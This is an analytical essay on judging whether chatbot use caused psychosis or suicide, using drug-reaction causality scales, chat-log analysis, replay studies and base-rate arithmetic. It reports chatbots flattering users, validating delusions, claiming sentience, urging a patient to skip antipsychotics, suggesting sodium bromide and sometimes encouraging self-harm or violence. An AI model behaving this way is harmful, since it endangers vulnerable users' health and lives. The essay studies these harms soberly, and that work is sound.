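Naranjo and colleagues at the University of Toronto published their scale in 1981. It has ten questions, each worth between −1 and +2 points, and "do not know" always scores zero. A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". LiverTox, a US government reference on liver damage from drugs, includes the scale with rules for answering each question. The table treats chatbot use as the drug and Ms. A's first psychotic episode as the reaction. One column closely follows those rules, and the other resolves doubt on three items in favor of the chatbot hypothesis.

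| Question | Yes | No | Cautious score | Generous score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 2. Did the event appear after the exposure began? | +2 | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| 3. Did it improve after the exposure stopped, or with a specific antagonist? | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 4. Did it reappear when the exposure resumed? | +2 | −1 | 0 | +2 |
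| 5. Could other causes have produced it on their own? | −1 | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| 6. Did it reappear with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7. Was the drug at a toxic level in blood or other fluids? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8. Was it worse at a higher dose, or milder at a lower one? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9. Had the patient reacted similarly to this or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10. Did objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
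| Total | | | 2 (possible) | 6 (probable) |

The score on item 1 depends on what counts as a conclusive report. LiverTox accepts two published reports if they are detailed and convincing. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) lists 35 sources in a table and describes them as 35 clinical cases. They include opinion articles, a survey of 1,004 students, a review of press stories and the report on Ms. A herself. Several of the clinical reports do not claim that the chatbot caused the illness. If an assessor gives a point merely because such reports exist, doubtful cases will make later ones look stronger.

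Item 2 depends on whether Ms. A's delusion began before or after she started using the chatbot. She had never used one before and was in hospital soon after she started, which suggests that the chatbot use came first. But she may already have believed there was something she was "supposed to find" when she typed her first question about her brother. López González, in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, quotes one of Ms. A's doctors, Karthik Sarma, on another patient, who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic. The showers are a symptom of the mania, and heavy chatbot use can be one too. If Ms. A's delusion came first, item 2 scores −1 and the cautious total drops to −1, which is "doubtful".

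Items 3 and 4 concern dechallenge and rechallenge. Ms. A recovered after the hospital admitted her, but by then she was also taking an antipsychotic, had stopped her stimulant and was getting help to sleep. LiverTox gives no point for improvement that follows treatment of the underlying disease or another nonspecific therapy. Her relapse is just as hard to attribute to the chatbot, because her medication and sleep had changed along with her chatbot use. LiverTox also requires an unequivocal recurrence after a restart at a similar dose, and Ms. A was using a different model when she relapsed. The cautious column therefore lists the result as ambiguous. These two items account for three of the four points by which the columns differ.

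The rules for item 5 leave even more room for judgment. An alternative cause subtracts a point, but LiverTox says that a mere risk or susceptibility factor does not count as one. An assessor could decide that sleep loss, the stimulant and her mood disorder only made her susceptible, and answer "no" for +2. With the generous answers elsewhere, the total would be 9, or "definite". This would be hard to defend, because a "no" requires a systematic evaluation that excluded other causes, and her doctors had not yet ruled out bipolar disorder. Still, the same facts can score anywhere from "doubtful" to "definite". Court experts face a similar problem when they rule out rival causes one by one, a method called differential etiology.

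The remaining items contribute little. Item 8 scores zero because her exhaustion grew along with her conviction as the night went on. Item 9 scores zero because this was her first exposure. Item 10 clearly scores a point because clinicians observed the psychosis, but that confirms only that she was ill, not what caused her illness.

When more than one drug is under suspicion, LiverTox advises scoring each separately, treating the highest scorer as the cause, and considering whether the drugs interacted. Methylphenidate and the chatbot score the same on every item except the first, where even a cautious assessor would give methylphenidate a point because psychosis is a recognised reaction to stimulants. Methylphenidate therefore scores 3 and the chatbot 2, but treating methylphenidate alone as the cause would be a mistake if the episode would not have happened without both.

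### Questions that do not fit

Items 6 and 7 have no direct equivalent for chatbots. A blood level shows that enough of the drug reached the body to do harm. The nearest substitute is a complete, time-stamped chat log, which would show how long the person used the chatbot and whether the chatbot endorsed the belief before or after the person became certain of it. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanford plan to compare such logs with medical records. However, nobody has established how much validation is harmful, as has been done for drug levels in blood.

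A placebo test shows whether the reaction occurs without the active ingredient, so an equivalent test for chatbots requires deciding what that ingredient is. If it is validation, the placebo is a chatbot that talks with the user for just as long but does not encourage odd beliefs. Ms. A's second episode came close to this test, because her delusions returned largely without encouragement from GPT-5. An assessor who defines the exposure as using any chatbot could score the relapse as a positive rechallenge (+2), while one who defines it as a chatbot's encouragement could score it as a positive placebo test (−1). Neither score is reliable, given everything else that had changed, but the example shows why assessors need to define the exposure before scoring.

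Suicide creates a different difficulty because a person who has died cannot improve after stopping chatbot use or relapse after restarting it. Without points for those two items, or for the placebo and blood-level items, a case can score at most 8 and cannot be rated "definite". LiverTox allows credit for rechallenge when it would be unethical and the causal link is already well known, but applying that exception here would assume the causal link in dispute. A low score for a suicide may therefore reflect the scale's limits more than the chatbot's role.

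### A poisoning with a chemical trail

The items that fail for Ms. A work much better in a case that Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk describe in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape. He had read about the dangers of table salt and had decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he had replaced his salt with sodium bromide for three months.

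Bromide poisoning, or bromism, is a well-described cause of psychosis. The man's blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the reference range. He also had acne, fatigue, unsteadiness and great thirst, which fit the diagnosis. Over three weeks of treatment with fluids and an antipsychotic, his blood chemistry returned to normal and his psychosis improved. His doctors tapered the antipsychotic before he went home, and two weeks later he was still well without it.

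With bromide as the suspected drug, the Naranjo total is between 5 and 8, which counts as "probable". That includes a point for item 7, which was useless for Ms. A. The total would fall to 4 only if an assessor decided that his vitamin deficiencies alone could have caused the psychosis.

The score covers only the link between bromide and psychosis. The link between ChatGPT and bromide rests on the man's own account, because his doctors never saw the conversation. He recalled reading that bromide could be swapped for chloride, though probably for purposes such as cleaning. His story is credible, because when the doctors later asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answers included bromide, with a remark that context matters but no specific health warning. But he was already looking for a substitute and might have found bromide elsewhere. The chatbot contributed if he would not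 have taken bromide without it, and it seems fairly likely that he wouldn't have, since a doctor would hardly have suggested it.

Pierre and colleagues cite this as the only earlier clinical report they knew of. The man's psychosis came from a chemical, and nothing in the report suggests that the chatbot encouraged his delusions. The report is good evidence that bad advice can lead to psychosis through poisoning, but it gives no evidence that conversation alone can, so it shouldn't add a point to Ms. A's score on item 1.

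### Three reports from 2026

In the London case that Shah and Morrin describe, a man became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine, so the drugs are a rival explanation to the chatbot. His doctors' care plan included the words "no ChatGPT", and his sleep and insight improved over two weeks on olanzapine, an antipsychotic. During a second admission, he stopped taking olanzapine while still mildly manic, yet he recovered over the next few weeks. Medication therefore explains less of his recovery than of Ms. A's. But he was also off the other drugs, which can explain his improvement just as well as being off the chatbot can. He had taken psilocybin and ketamine a few times a year and had used AI for several years, apparently without becoming psychotic. Neither exposure was new, and a scale that scores one suspected cause at a time has no good way to represent an unusual combination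 of the two.

The chatbot's advice looked like a better explanation for his first refusal of olanzapine, since he accepted the drug once he was on the ward and his access to the chatbot was restricted. But he refused it again after agreeing to keep away from the chatbot. The advice may have made the difference the first time, but he evidently had other reasons for not wanting the drug.

For Aquilina's 13-year-old patient, bipolar disorder is the main alternative explanation. She came to hospital with a mild fever and a fast pulse after a week of cold symptoms, total insomnia and fluctuating confusion, and had been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks. That combination could suggest delirium from a physical illness, though extensive tests found none. Her manic symptoms cleared in three weeks on olanzapine and a short course of sedatives. About two months after she first came to hospital,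 she had a depressive episode, as one would expect in bipolar disorder whatever had set off the mania.

The chatbot may still have hastened the first episode by keeping her up at night. She had also asked it about ancestral practices and later heard the voices of ancestors, which weakly suggests that it shaped what she experienced. But she raised that subject herself, and an existing interest in ancestors could explain both the questions and the voices.

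The 19-year-old whom Palaniyappan and Krishnadas treated was psychotic before his heavy chatbot use began. If the outcome is the onset of his illness, item 2 scores −1 and the evidence that the chatbot contributed is weak. They focused instead on the failure of his treatment. When he worried about his antipsychotic tablets, the chatbot agreed that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses. His doctors switched him to a long-acting injection, which works for weeks, so he had no daily dose to skip. Over about three months his delusions weakened, and his clinical stability closely tracked his acceptance of the injections.

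The switch was a more informative test than taking the chatbot away, because it blocked the route by which the advice could do harm. His improvement supports the idea that missed tablets had caused the treatment to fail. It is weaker evidence that Noah caused him to miss them, since many people with psychosis stop their tablets without any encouragement, and Palaniyappan and Krishnadas mention his lack of insight as another possible reason. He also cut back on the chatbot, had weekly education sessions and joined a social group over the same months. A blood test for the antipsychotic before the switch could have confirmed that he was missing doses, but they do not report one.

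### How well assessors agree

A method is of limited use if two competent people get different answers from it. The usual measure of agreement is kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa measures agreement between assessors, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. According to Mouton and colleagues, Naranjo and colleagues reported that their scale raised kappa between pairs of assessors from 0.21–0.37 to 0.69–0.86, but two later studies found it no more consistent than unstructured judgement. In one comparison summarised by LiverTox, two reviewers applied the Naranjo scale to 225 suspected liver injuries and agreed on 45% of cases (kappa 0.17). With a scale designed for liver injury, they agreed on 72% (kappa 0.71). A scale designed for chatbot cases might bring a similar gain.

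Mouton and colleagues compared the WHO-UMC system with the Liverpool tool, a flowchart based on the Naranjo questions. Four experienced assessors rated 48 drug-event pairs, with two using each method on every pair. Agreement between assessors (kappa) was 0.61 for WHO-UMC and 0.27 for the flowchart. The assessors disagreed most about whether an underlying disease was responsible and whether objective evidence supported the drug's role. The physician and the clinical pharmacologist answered the question about disease differently from the two pharmacists. Doctors and pharmacists had similarly disagreed over alternative causes in Naranjo's original study.

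The Liverpool tool's designers had reached better agreement with it. *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment* (Gallagher, Kirkham and colleagues, 2011) attributes the remaining disagreement to issues such as how likely other explanations seem, which varies with an assessor's experience and profession. Chatbot cases depend on the same judgment. A psychiatrist who treats mania every week may see Ms. A's lost sleep as a sufficient explanation, while someone who studies chatbots may give more weight to the chatbot's replies.

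### Language models as assessors

Regulators receive far more reports than experts can read, so in 2026 several groups tested whether language models could do the scoring. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*, gave four models from OpenAI and Google 337 pairs of drugs and events from the American drug safety database. Agreement between each model and the experts' majority verdict, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.37 to 0.64. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, correctly identified about 90% of the cases the experts called "unlikely" but only 28% of those they called "possible", the category into which most chatbot reports would fall. The experts reached a kappa of 0.76 with one another, but only after failing a first trial round and discussing how to interpret the criteria.

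In *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance*, Lopez, Boccia and Sessa (2026) split the Naranjo questions among four AI agents, and a human assessor then turned the agents' reasoning into scores. Across 1,562 pairs, the final category matched the experts' 79% of the time, with a kappa of 0.59. On the question about alternative causes, raw agreement was 85% but kappa was only 0.27, because the answer was the same for most pairs and chance alone would have produced a lot of agreement.

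In the same study, both the experts and the system scored rechallenge, placebo, blood level, dose and previous reactions as zero for every pair. These items make up half of the scale, and they added nothing even for ordinary drugs because the reports lacked the information. One of the agents also classed all psychiatric disorders as subjective symptoms, so Ms. A would lose the point for objective evidence that she gets under LiverTox's rules.

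Heckmann, Papoutsi and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment*, tested much smaller models trained on medical text. The best model matched the experts' final Naranjo category in 63% of 150 reports. Its score with a WHO method was 23%, but the paper describes the steps of the WHO's procedure for vaccine reactions, not the six categories. When information was missing, the experts often answered "unknown", while the models tended to give confident answers. The two experts agreed on every question in all 150 reports, which is surprising given how much assessors disagreed in the other studies.

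Stronger models released since these tests may well score better, but they still can't recover details that a short report leaves out, such as whether the person had slept.

### The charge of false precision

One could object that this scoring presents guesswork as measurement. The Naranjo scale is called a probability scale, but a score of 6 is not a probability, and "probable" does not mean that the chance of causation is above 50%. Nothing about Ms. A's illness justifies giving the order of events exactly twice as many points as recovery after stopping. Mouton and colleagues themselves conclude that a rating expresses the assessor's uncertainty about the evidence and is not a property of the reaction. Newspapers and lawyers who quote "probable, 6 points" will probably omit this caveat.

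The objection is right about the totals but weaker against the questions. An expert who gives an overall opinion without a scale also weighs timing, recovery and other causes, but readers can't see how. With the ten answers written down, they can see where two assessors disagree and what information would help. For Ms. A, it would help to know when she first mentioned the idea about her brother, whether she used the chatbot in hospital, and how long she had been using both the chatbot and the stimulant again before she relapsed. Her doctors or her logs could probably supply most of that.

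This defence works only if assessors publish the answers along with the total, because a zero can mean either "no" or "nobody knows". Missing information can even raise the score. Ms. A loses a point on item 5 because her doctors took a careful history and found other plausible causes. A news story about the same night that never mentioned her medication or her sleep would score zero on that item, one point higher.

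## What chat logs can show

Some of the details missing from Ms. A's assessment, such as when she first mentioned the idea about her brother, would be in her chat log. A report of a suspected drug reaction rarely includes more about the exposure than the drug's name, the dose and the dates. A complete chat log contains the whole exposure, meaning everything the chatbot wrote, along with everything the user wrote and usually the time of each message. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of a *New York Times* analysis, draws on Allan Brooks's entire ChatGPT history, in which he wrote 90,000 words and the chatbot wrote more than a million.

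A chat log leaves out nearly everything outside the conversation, such as how the user slept, what drugs they took, and what their friends told them. It also doesn't record whether the user believed what they typed. To draw conclusions about causes from a log, an analyst needs a method for deciding which passages matter.

### Process tracing

Process tracing is a way of investigating the cause of a single event, and political scientists use it to explain things like wars and revolutions. The investigator writes down the rival explanations, works out what traces each would have left, and then looks for them. TASO's *Process tracing briefing*, from a British education research centre, credits the political scientist Stephen Van Evera with distinguishing four kinds of test. Applied to chat logs, they look like this:

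- A straw-in-the-wind test shifts the balance only slightly. A user's messages might get longer after the chatbot praises them, for example.
- An explanation has to pass a hoop test to survive, but passing proves little. If someone claims that the chatbot introduced a belief, the belief must be absent from everything the user wrote earlier.
- Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports an explanation, while failing only weakens it. A user might carry out an odd and specific suggestion an hour after the chatbot made it.
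- A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and rules out the others. BetterEvaluation, a website about evaluation methods, warns that such evidence is rarely available.

An essay in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014* connects these tests to Bayesian reasoning, which gives a rule for how far a piece of evidence should change one's mind:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence under explanation A / probability of the evidence under explanation B)

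A passage that is equally likely under both explanations changes nothing, however shocking it is to read.

### An invented log under three explanations

On a Monday evening, Nora asks a chatbot to help her complain about a noisy neighbour. She mentions that his light often comes on when she gets home. The chatbot replies that this could be a pattern and suggests keeping a diary. Over the next two days she reports more matches but adds that it is probably nothing, and the chatbot answers that so many matches are unlikely to be chance. On Wednesday she is still writing at three in the morning. On Thursday night she writes that the neighbour is definitely watching her. The chatbot agrees and suggests putting foil behind her curtains. On Friday she says that she has put up the foil and that the radio has started commenting on her movements. The chatbot had never mentioned the radio. On Sunday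 her sister takes her to hospital with psychosis.

The chatbot may have strengthened her belief. Alternatively, a psychosis may already have been developing and would have run the same course without the chatbot, or sleep loss may have caused both the late-night chatting and the illness.

| Question | Chatbot contributed | Illness already developing | Sleep loss caused both | Nora's log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
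| Who introduced the belief? | The chatbot, or Nora tentatively | Nora, perhaps before Monday | Nora, after bad nights | Nora noticed the light, and the chatbot called it a pattern |
| When did her conviction rise? | After validation | Steadily, whatever the replies | After the worst nights | After validation and a late night |
| Did she act on a suggestion? | Yes, soon afterwards | Only if it suited her own plans | Only if it suited her own plans | Yes, the next day |
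| Were there new symptoms? | Mostly on themes from the chat | On any theme | On any theme | Yes, on a theme absent from the chat |

The foil is the strongest evidence in the log. Suppose the chance that she would put up foil that day was 60% if the suggestion influenced her and 5% if it did not. Someone who began with even odds that it influenced her should now put them at 12 to 1. But this concerns only one action, and she might have been just as ill without putting up any foil.

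Her growing conviction is weaker evidence of the chatbot's influence, although it looks more important. The chatbot validated nearly everything she wrote, so almost any rise in her conviction would have followed validation. If the chance of seeing this sequence was 90% with the chatbot's influence and 75% without it, the likelihood ratio is only 1.2. The chat log would be much more informative if the chatbot had sometimes disagreed with her and her conviction had fallen each time.

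The radio evidence favours the explanation that her illness was progressing independently of the chatbot. Someone who blames the chatbot could argue that it had taught her to look for hidden signals everywhere. TASO advises that the more an investigator modifies an explanation to fit awkward evidence, the more important it is to derive new predictions and test them. If the chatbot did teach her this, the log should contain earlier replies that encouraged her to look for signals beyond the neighbour's light.

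Sleep loss remains a possible cause because the late night came just before she became certain. The log can't show whether the chatbot kept her awake or she was talking to it because she was already awake. Her sister might know how she had been sleeping before Monday.

### The logs of 19 users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines real logs on a much larger scale. The researchers advertised for people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, received more logs through the Human Line Project, and accepted some participants referred by journalists. They excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions, which is why delusions appear in all 19 that remained. These logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, and nearly half of the messages come from two people.

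After reading samples, the team drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do in a message, such as expressing suicidal thoughts or claiming to be sentient. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then applied the codes, processing each message together with the three before it. Human raters checked 560 of its decisions. Agreement beyond chance (kappa) was 0.57 between the model and the majority of raters, and 0.61 among the raters. In the half of these decisions that the team drew at random, the model applied a code 49 times and the human majority 25 times, so rates based on the model's labels are probably too high. Two researchers read every message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and kept 69 of the 81 flags for suicidal thoughts and 82 of the 133 for violent thoughts.

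Their main findings were:

- More than 70% of chatbot messages were sycophantic, and 37.5% attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas.
- Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs.
- When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred them to help 56.4% of the time. It encouraged or facilitated self-harm 9.9% of the time.
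- When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases. The paper gives the rate of encouragement as 33.3% in one place and 17% in another.

The logs come from 19 people who developed delusions, with no comparison group. If chatbots flatter users who stay well just as often, flattery alone can't explain why these 19 people developed delusions. It could still be a component cause that harms only people who are vulnerable in other ways, but a study would need logs from users who stayed well to find out.

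Moore and colleagues also used a regression to predict how many messages remained in a conversation after each message, given the message's relative position in it. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. This does not establish that the chatbot's affection kept users talking.

The calculation does not support that conclusion, because it adjusts for a message's relative position in the conversation. Once that position is fixed, the number of messages remaining depends only on the conversation's total length. A message halfway through a 1,000-message conversation has 500 messages after it, and one halfway through a 100-message conversation has 50. So the result shows only that romantic messages are more common in long conversations. Affection may prolong a conversation, a long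 conversation may give affection time to develop, or loneliness may lead a user both to express affection and to talk for longer. Moore and colleagues write that such topics "could promote or result from" excessive use, but they conclude that relational themes "promoted" very long conversations.

### Modelling influence in both directions

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) uses the order of messages to investigate who influences whom. The study analysed 390,447 messages from 19 people, recruited partly through the same support group, and labelled each by whether it endorsed a delusion. Its model has four pathways: from chatbot to user, from user to chatbot, and from each party's earlier messages to its own later ones.

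On each pathway, delusional messages add to a running total, z, which fades with every turn:

z now = e^(−λ) × (z one turn ago + new delusional messages)

Influence fades at a decay rate λ, with a half-life of ln(2)/λ turns. The model multiplies z by a strength, β, and adds the result to the log-odds that the next message endorses a delusion. Influence builds up if new delusional messages arrive before the influence of the old ones has faded.

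The second column of the table works out what their average estimates imply for a single delusional message.

| Pathway | Odds that the next message is delusional multiply by | Half-life in turns | Average influence (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to user | 1.7 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to chatbot | 3.5 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| User to self | 2.1 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to self | 2.6 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

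A delusional message from the user strongly affects the chatbot's next reply, but the effect soon fades. The chatbot's effect on the user is weaker at first but lasts longer. On average, the largest influence is that of the chatbot on its own later replies. This is plausible because a language model's input includes its earlier replies.

To test whether the user's delusions developed independently of the chatbot, Mehta and colleagues removed the pathway from chatbot to user and refitted the model. The fit became much worse (a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 on three degrees of freedom). The chatbot's messages therefore help to predict what the user will say next, even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages. Statisticians call this Granger causality, although it describes prediction rather than causation. Mehta and colleagues describe such dependence as necessary but not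 sufficient for causal influence, and note that an unobserved confounder could produce it.

The labels also record only whether a message endorses a delusion, not how firmly the user believes it, and they contain errors. Human raters agreed with the automated labeller on about two-thirds of the user messages it marked as delusional. A user who is becoming convinced of a delusion might only hint at it, and the labeller might miss the hint. If the chatbot then gave an openly delusional reply and the user went on to state the belief outright, the model would count this as chatbot influence even if the user had been about to state the belief anyway, because the chatbot's reply was a clearer sign of the user's state than the user's own earlier message.

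The model also resets every running total to zero when a new conversation begins, although people remember earlier chats. Because everyone in the sample had delusions, the estimates may not apply to users who resist a chatbot's suggestions. The study makes it less likely that the chatbot merely echoes the user, but it doesn't show how many of these 19 people would have stayed well with a different chatbot.

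### Replaying the conversation with another model

Influence on the chatbot is much easier to study than influence on the user, because researchers can give a chatbot the same conversation history repeatedly and change one thing at a time. In counterfactual replay, they give a different model the conversation up to a certain message and compare its reply with the original.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed 589 excerpts, mostly about 20 messages long, from the chat logs of 18 users. The model being tested answered each user message in turn. The researchers scored each reply and then discarded it, so that the next reply again followed the original conversation. On their measure of delusional behaviour, the original chatbots scored 86.2% and GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, scored 15.6%.

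When GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o were given the same excerpts, GPT-5.4 scored about 35 percentage points lower for this behaviour. This is a fairer comparison than the gap of about 70 points between GPT-5.4 and the original replies, even though most of those came from GPT-4o. GPT-4o itself scored only 50.3% when the researchers replayed the excerpts to it. They had selected excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly, and a model whose replies vary will usually do better on a second attempt. The replay also lacked the hidden instructions, memory of other conversations and exact model version behind the original replies. Replaying the worst excerpt from a plaintiff's chat logs to a newer model, without also rerunning the old one, will exaggerate the difference in the same way.

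The length of the chat history also matters. After a user expressed suicidal thoughts, chatbots failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, and 41.1% of the time when 350 earlier messages were added.

*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) found that a long conversation history can have opposite effects on different models. One of the researchers played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5 Instant. The team then gave five models the same worrying messages with none, 50 or all 116 turns of this history. Human raters, who did not know which model they were reading, scored the replies for risk from 0 to 3. GPT-4o's average rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 with 50 turns and 2.12 with all 116. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more as the history grew, and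 averaged 0.26 and 0.12 across all conditions.

What another model would have said therefore depends on when in the conversation it replaces the first one. Nicholls and colleagues used one invented user and, with few exceptions, one reply per prompt. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticises that study for testing few models and improvising the conversation. In its own test, 15 models followed four distinct trajectories over 30 scripted days.

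With simulated users, researchers can change a chatbot's reply and see how the conversation continues. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues had a language model play users with vulnerabilities such as psychosis or mania in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. They replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a safer one, then continued both versions. The chatbot's next reply was less concerning in the edited version, and a difference remained over five further turns. This is experimental evidence that a chatbot's earlier messages affect its later ones, which Mehta and colleagues could only infer from the order of messages. It is weaker evidence about patients because, as Weilnhammer and colleagues caution, the simulated users are not calibrated to real ones.

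### What the person would have done

A replay shows what another model would have said, but not what the person would have done. Each user message in the original log responds to the reply the user actually received, so once the other model replies differently, the rest of the log no longer shows how the conversation would have gone. Nora might have accepted a calm explanation about the neighbour's light, or she might have argued, started a new chat, or gone to a forum.

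In some simulations, the user's outcome is fixed from the start. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) built 2,160 scenarios from 18 reported cases and ran them on four models. An automated judge rated 37% of the classified replies as making further harm more likely. On average, 87% of GPT-5's replies were helpful, compared with 26% for a model popular for role-play. But GPT-5, one of the four models tested, had written all the user messages in advance, and the user got worse in every scenario whatever the chatbot said. The study can therefore compare the quality of replies, but it cannot estimate how many users each model would have harmed.

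Suppose replaying a chat log with another model indicates a 90% chance that it would have given a safer reply, and there is a 30% chance that a safer reply would have prevented the harm. The chance that switching models would have prevented the harm through that reply is 0.9 × 0.3, or 27%. Replay can make only the first figure more accurate. The second depends on the person and may be low for someone with a firm delusion.

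Occasionally a user switches chatbots in real life. Brooks took his theory to Google's Gemini, which eventually told him that the theory wasn't possible, and Fortune (2025) reports that Gemini helped him stop believing it. This is better evidence than a replay because it includes his reaction. But Michigan Public (2026) reports that he had already begun to doubt the theory because none of the authorities he contacted had responded. He may have accepted Gemini's answer because he already had doubts, and he might have dismissed it a week earlier.

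### Partial, deleted and selected logs

All of these methods work best with a complete log, which analysts rarely have. Five of the 19 participants in Moore and colleagues' original study supplied only a single conversation. Eight sent PDF or Word files that gave the researchers neither message times nor the name of the model. An analyst with such a file can't check whether the person was chatting late at night or tell which model to rerun.

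Even an official export needs interpretation. ChatGPT saves a conversation as a branching tree, because a user can edit an earlier message or ask for a new reply. Moore and colleagues had to follow one branch per conversation for their counts, but in a single case the abandoned branches may be the most revealing part. Someone who regenerated a sceptical answer five times until the chatbot agreed was probably convinced already. Exports can also contain messages that influenced the replies but never appeared on the user's screen.

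Deleted chats are hardest to deal with when the question is who introduced a belief. TASO's briefing gives the example of feeling for change in your pocket. Finding none is good evidence that there is none, because you would have felt it. Likewise, if a complete export covers two years and the user first expresses the belief after the chatbot suggests it, its absence from the earlier chats is evidence that the chatbot introduced it. If the user deleted half the chats, or the family has only the last month, that absence is very weak evidence. The belief may also have appeared first in a diary or in messages to a friend.

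People who release logs usually choose what to release. Journalists print the most striking exchanges, doctors publish short excerpts, as Ms. A's did, and lawyers on each side quote what helps them until a court orders fuller disclosure. Brooks's transcript is more than 3,000 pages long, so accurate excerpts could make his chatbot look either reckless or careful. In Moore and colleagues' data, the chatbot discouraged self-harm after more than half of the messages expressing suicidal thoughts and encouraged or facilitated it after about a tenth. From such logs, a family could accurately quote a page of harmful replies and a company several pages of protective ones.

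## Coincidence and selection in the published cases

Most readers see only parts of a chat log, and they hear about only a few of the people who fell ill or died while using a chatbot. Those few can still make an alarming list. But a very large number of users would fall ill or die even if chatbots had no effect on anyone's mental health, so the length of the list is weak evidence against chatbots.

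### How many coincidences to expect

ChatGPT and its sister products had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). The World Health Organization estimates that roughly 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If these users died at that rate, and the products neither caused nor prevented a single death, the number of suicides among them would be:

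1,200,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 108,000 a year

That is about 2,100 a week, and most of these people would have used the product shortly before they died.

For psychosis, the calculation depends on the rate of first episodes, which varies several-fold between places. At a round figure of 25 per 100,000 people a year, 300,000 users would have a first episode each year, or almost 6,000 a week.

Both results are rough, partly because chatbot users are probably younger than the general population. In most countries suicide is more common among older people, so 108,000 may be too high. Psychosis usually begins in the late teens or twenties, so 300,000 may be too low. A better calculation would multiply the number of users in each age group and country by the rate for that group. But even if both figures were ten times too high, more than 10,000 suicides and 30,000 first episodes of psychosis would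 still occur among users each year by coincidence.

One could object that the published cases involve people who talked to a chatbot for hours on end, and that few users do. This seems right, at least for teenagers. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports OpenAI's figure that fewer than 2% of teenage users interact with the chatbot for over three hours straight. The table therefore narrows the group twice, using invented percentages. It first assumes that 1% of all users are heavy users, and then that one in ten of the heavy users who fall ill or die had talked to the chatbot about the distress or the strange belief in question.

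| Group | Suicides a year by coincidence | First psychotic episodes a year by coincidence |
|---|---|---|
| All weekly users | 108,000 | 300,000 |
| Heavy users | 1,080 | 3,000 |
| Heavy users who discussed the problem with the chatbot | 108 | 300 |

The last row is probably too low, because people in a crisis are more likely than others to spend the night talking to a chatbot, and to talk about the crisis. Even 108 and 300 are more than the number of cases that have made the news in any year so far, so coincidence could produce as many cases as the news has reported in a year.

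This doesn't mean that the published cases are coincidences. If chatbots raised or lowered the suicide rate among users by 5%, there would be 5,400 more or fewer deaths a year, but a newspaper reader would see much the same list of tragedies either way. The calculation also concerns only the number of cases. A log of a chatbot pressing a specific suggestion on someone who then carried it out is evidence about that person's case, however many other cases are coincidences.

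Counting cases worked for thalidomide because the expected number of limb defects was close to zero. Counting delusions about chatbots would not work the same way, because nobody could have had one before chatbots existed, by definition. The count would include someone who would have developed schizophrenia anyway and who, in 1995, would have believed that the television was sending messages.

### What would be a surprising number

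It would be surprising if users fell ill more often than comparable non-users. Suppose that non-users have 25 first psychotic episodes per 100,000 people a year. If a researcher followed 100,000 heavy users for a year and found 30 episodes, the excess would mean little, because chance alone would produce 30 or more almost one time in five. With a million heavy users, the same 20% excess would be 300 episodes against an expected 250, and chance would produce 300 or more only about one time in a thousand.

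The researcher would then have ruled out chance but not confounding, because troubled people may be more likely to seek chatbots. Surveys cited in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found that between 24% and 48.7% of users turned to chatbots for help with their mental health.

Finding comparable non-users is also getting harder. Where most teenagers use chatbots, those who don't are unusual. They may have stricter parents, no phone in the bedroom and more sleep, any of which could protect them. It might be better to compare heavy users with light users of the same age, sex and psychiatric history, although the heavy users may still be lonelier or sleep worse in ways that databases don't record.

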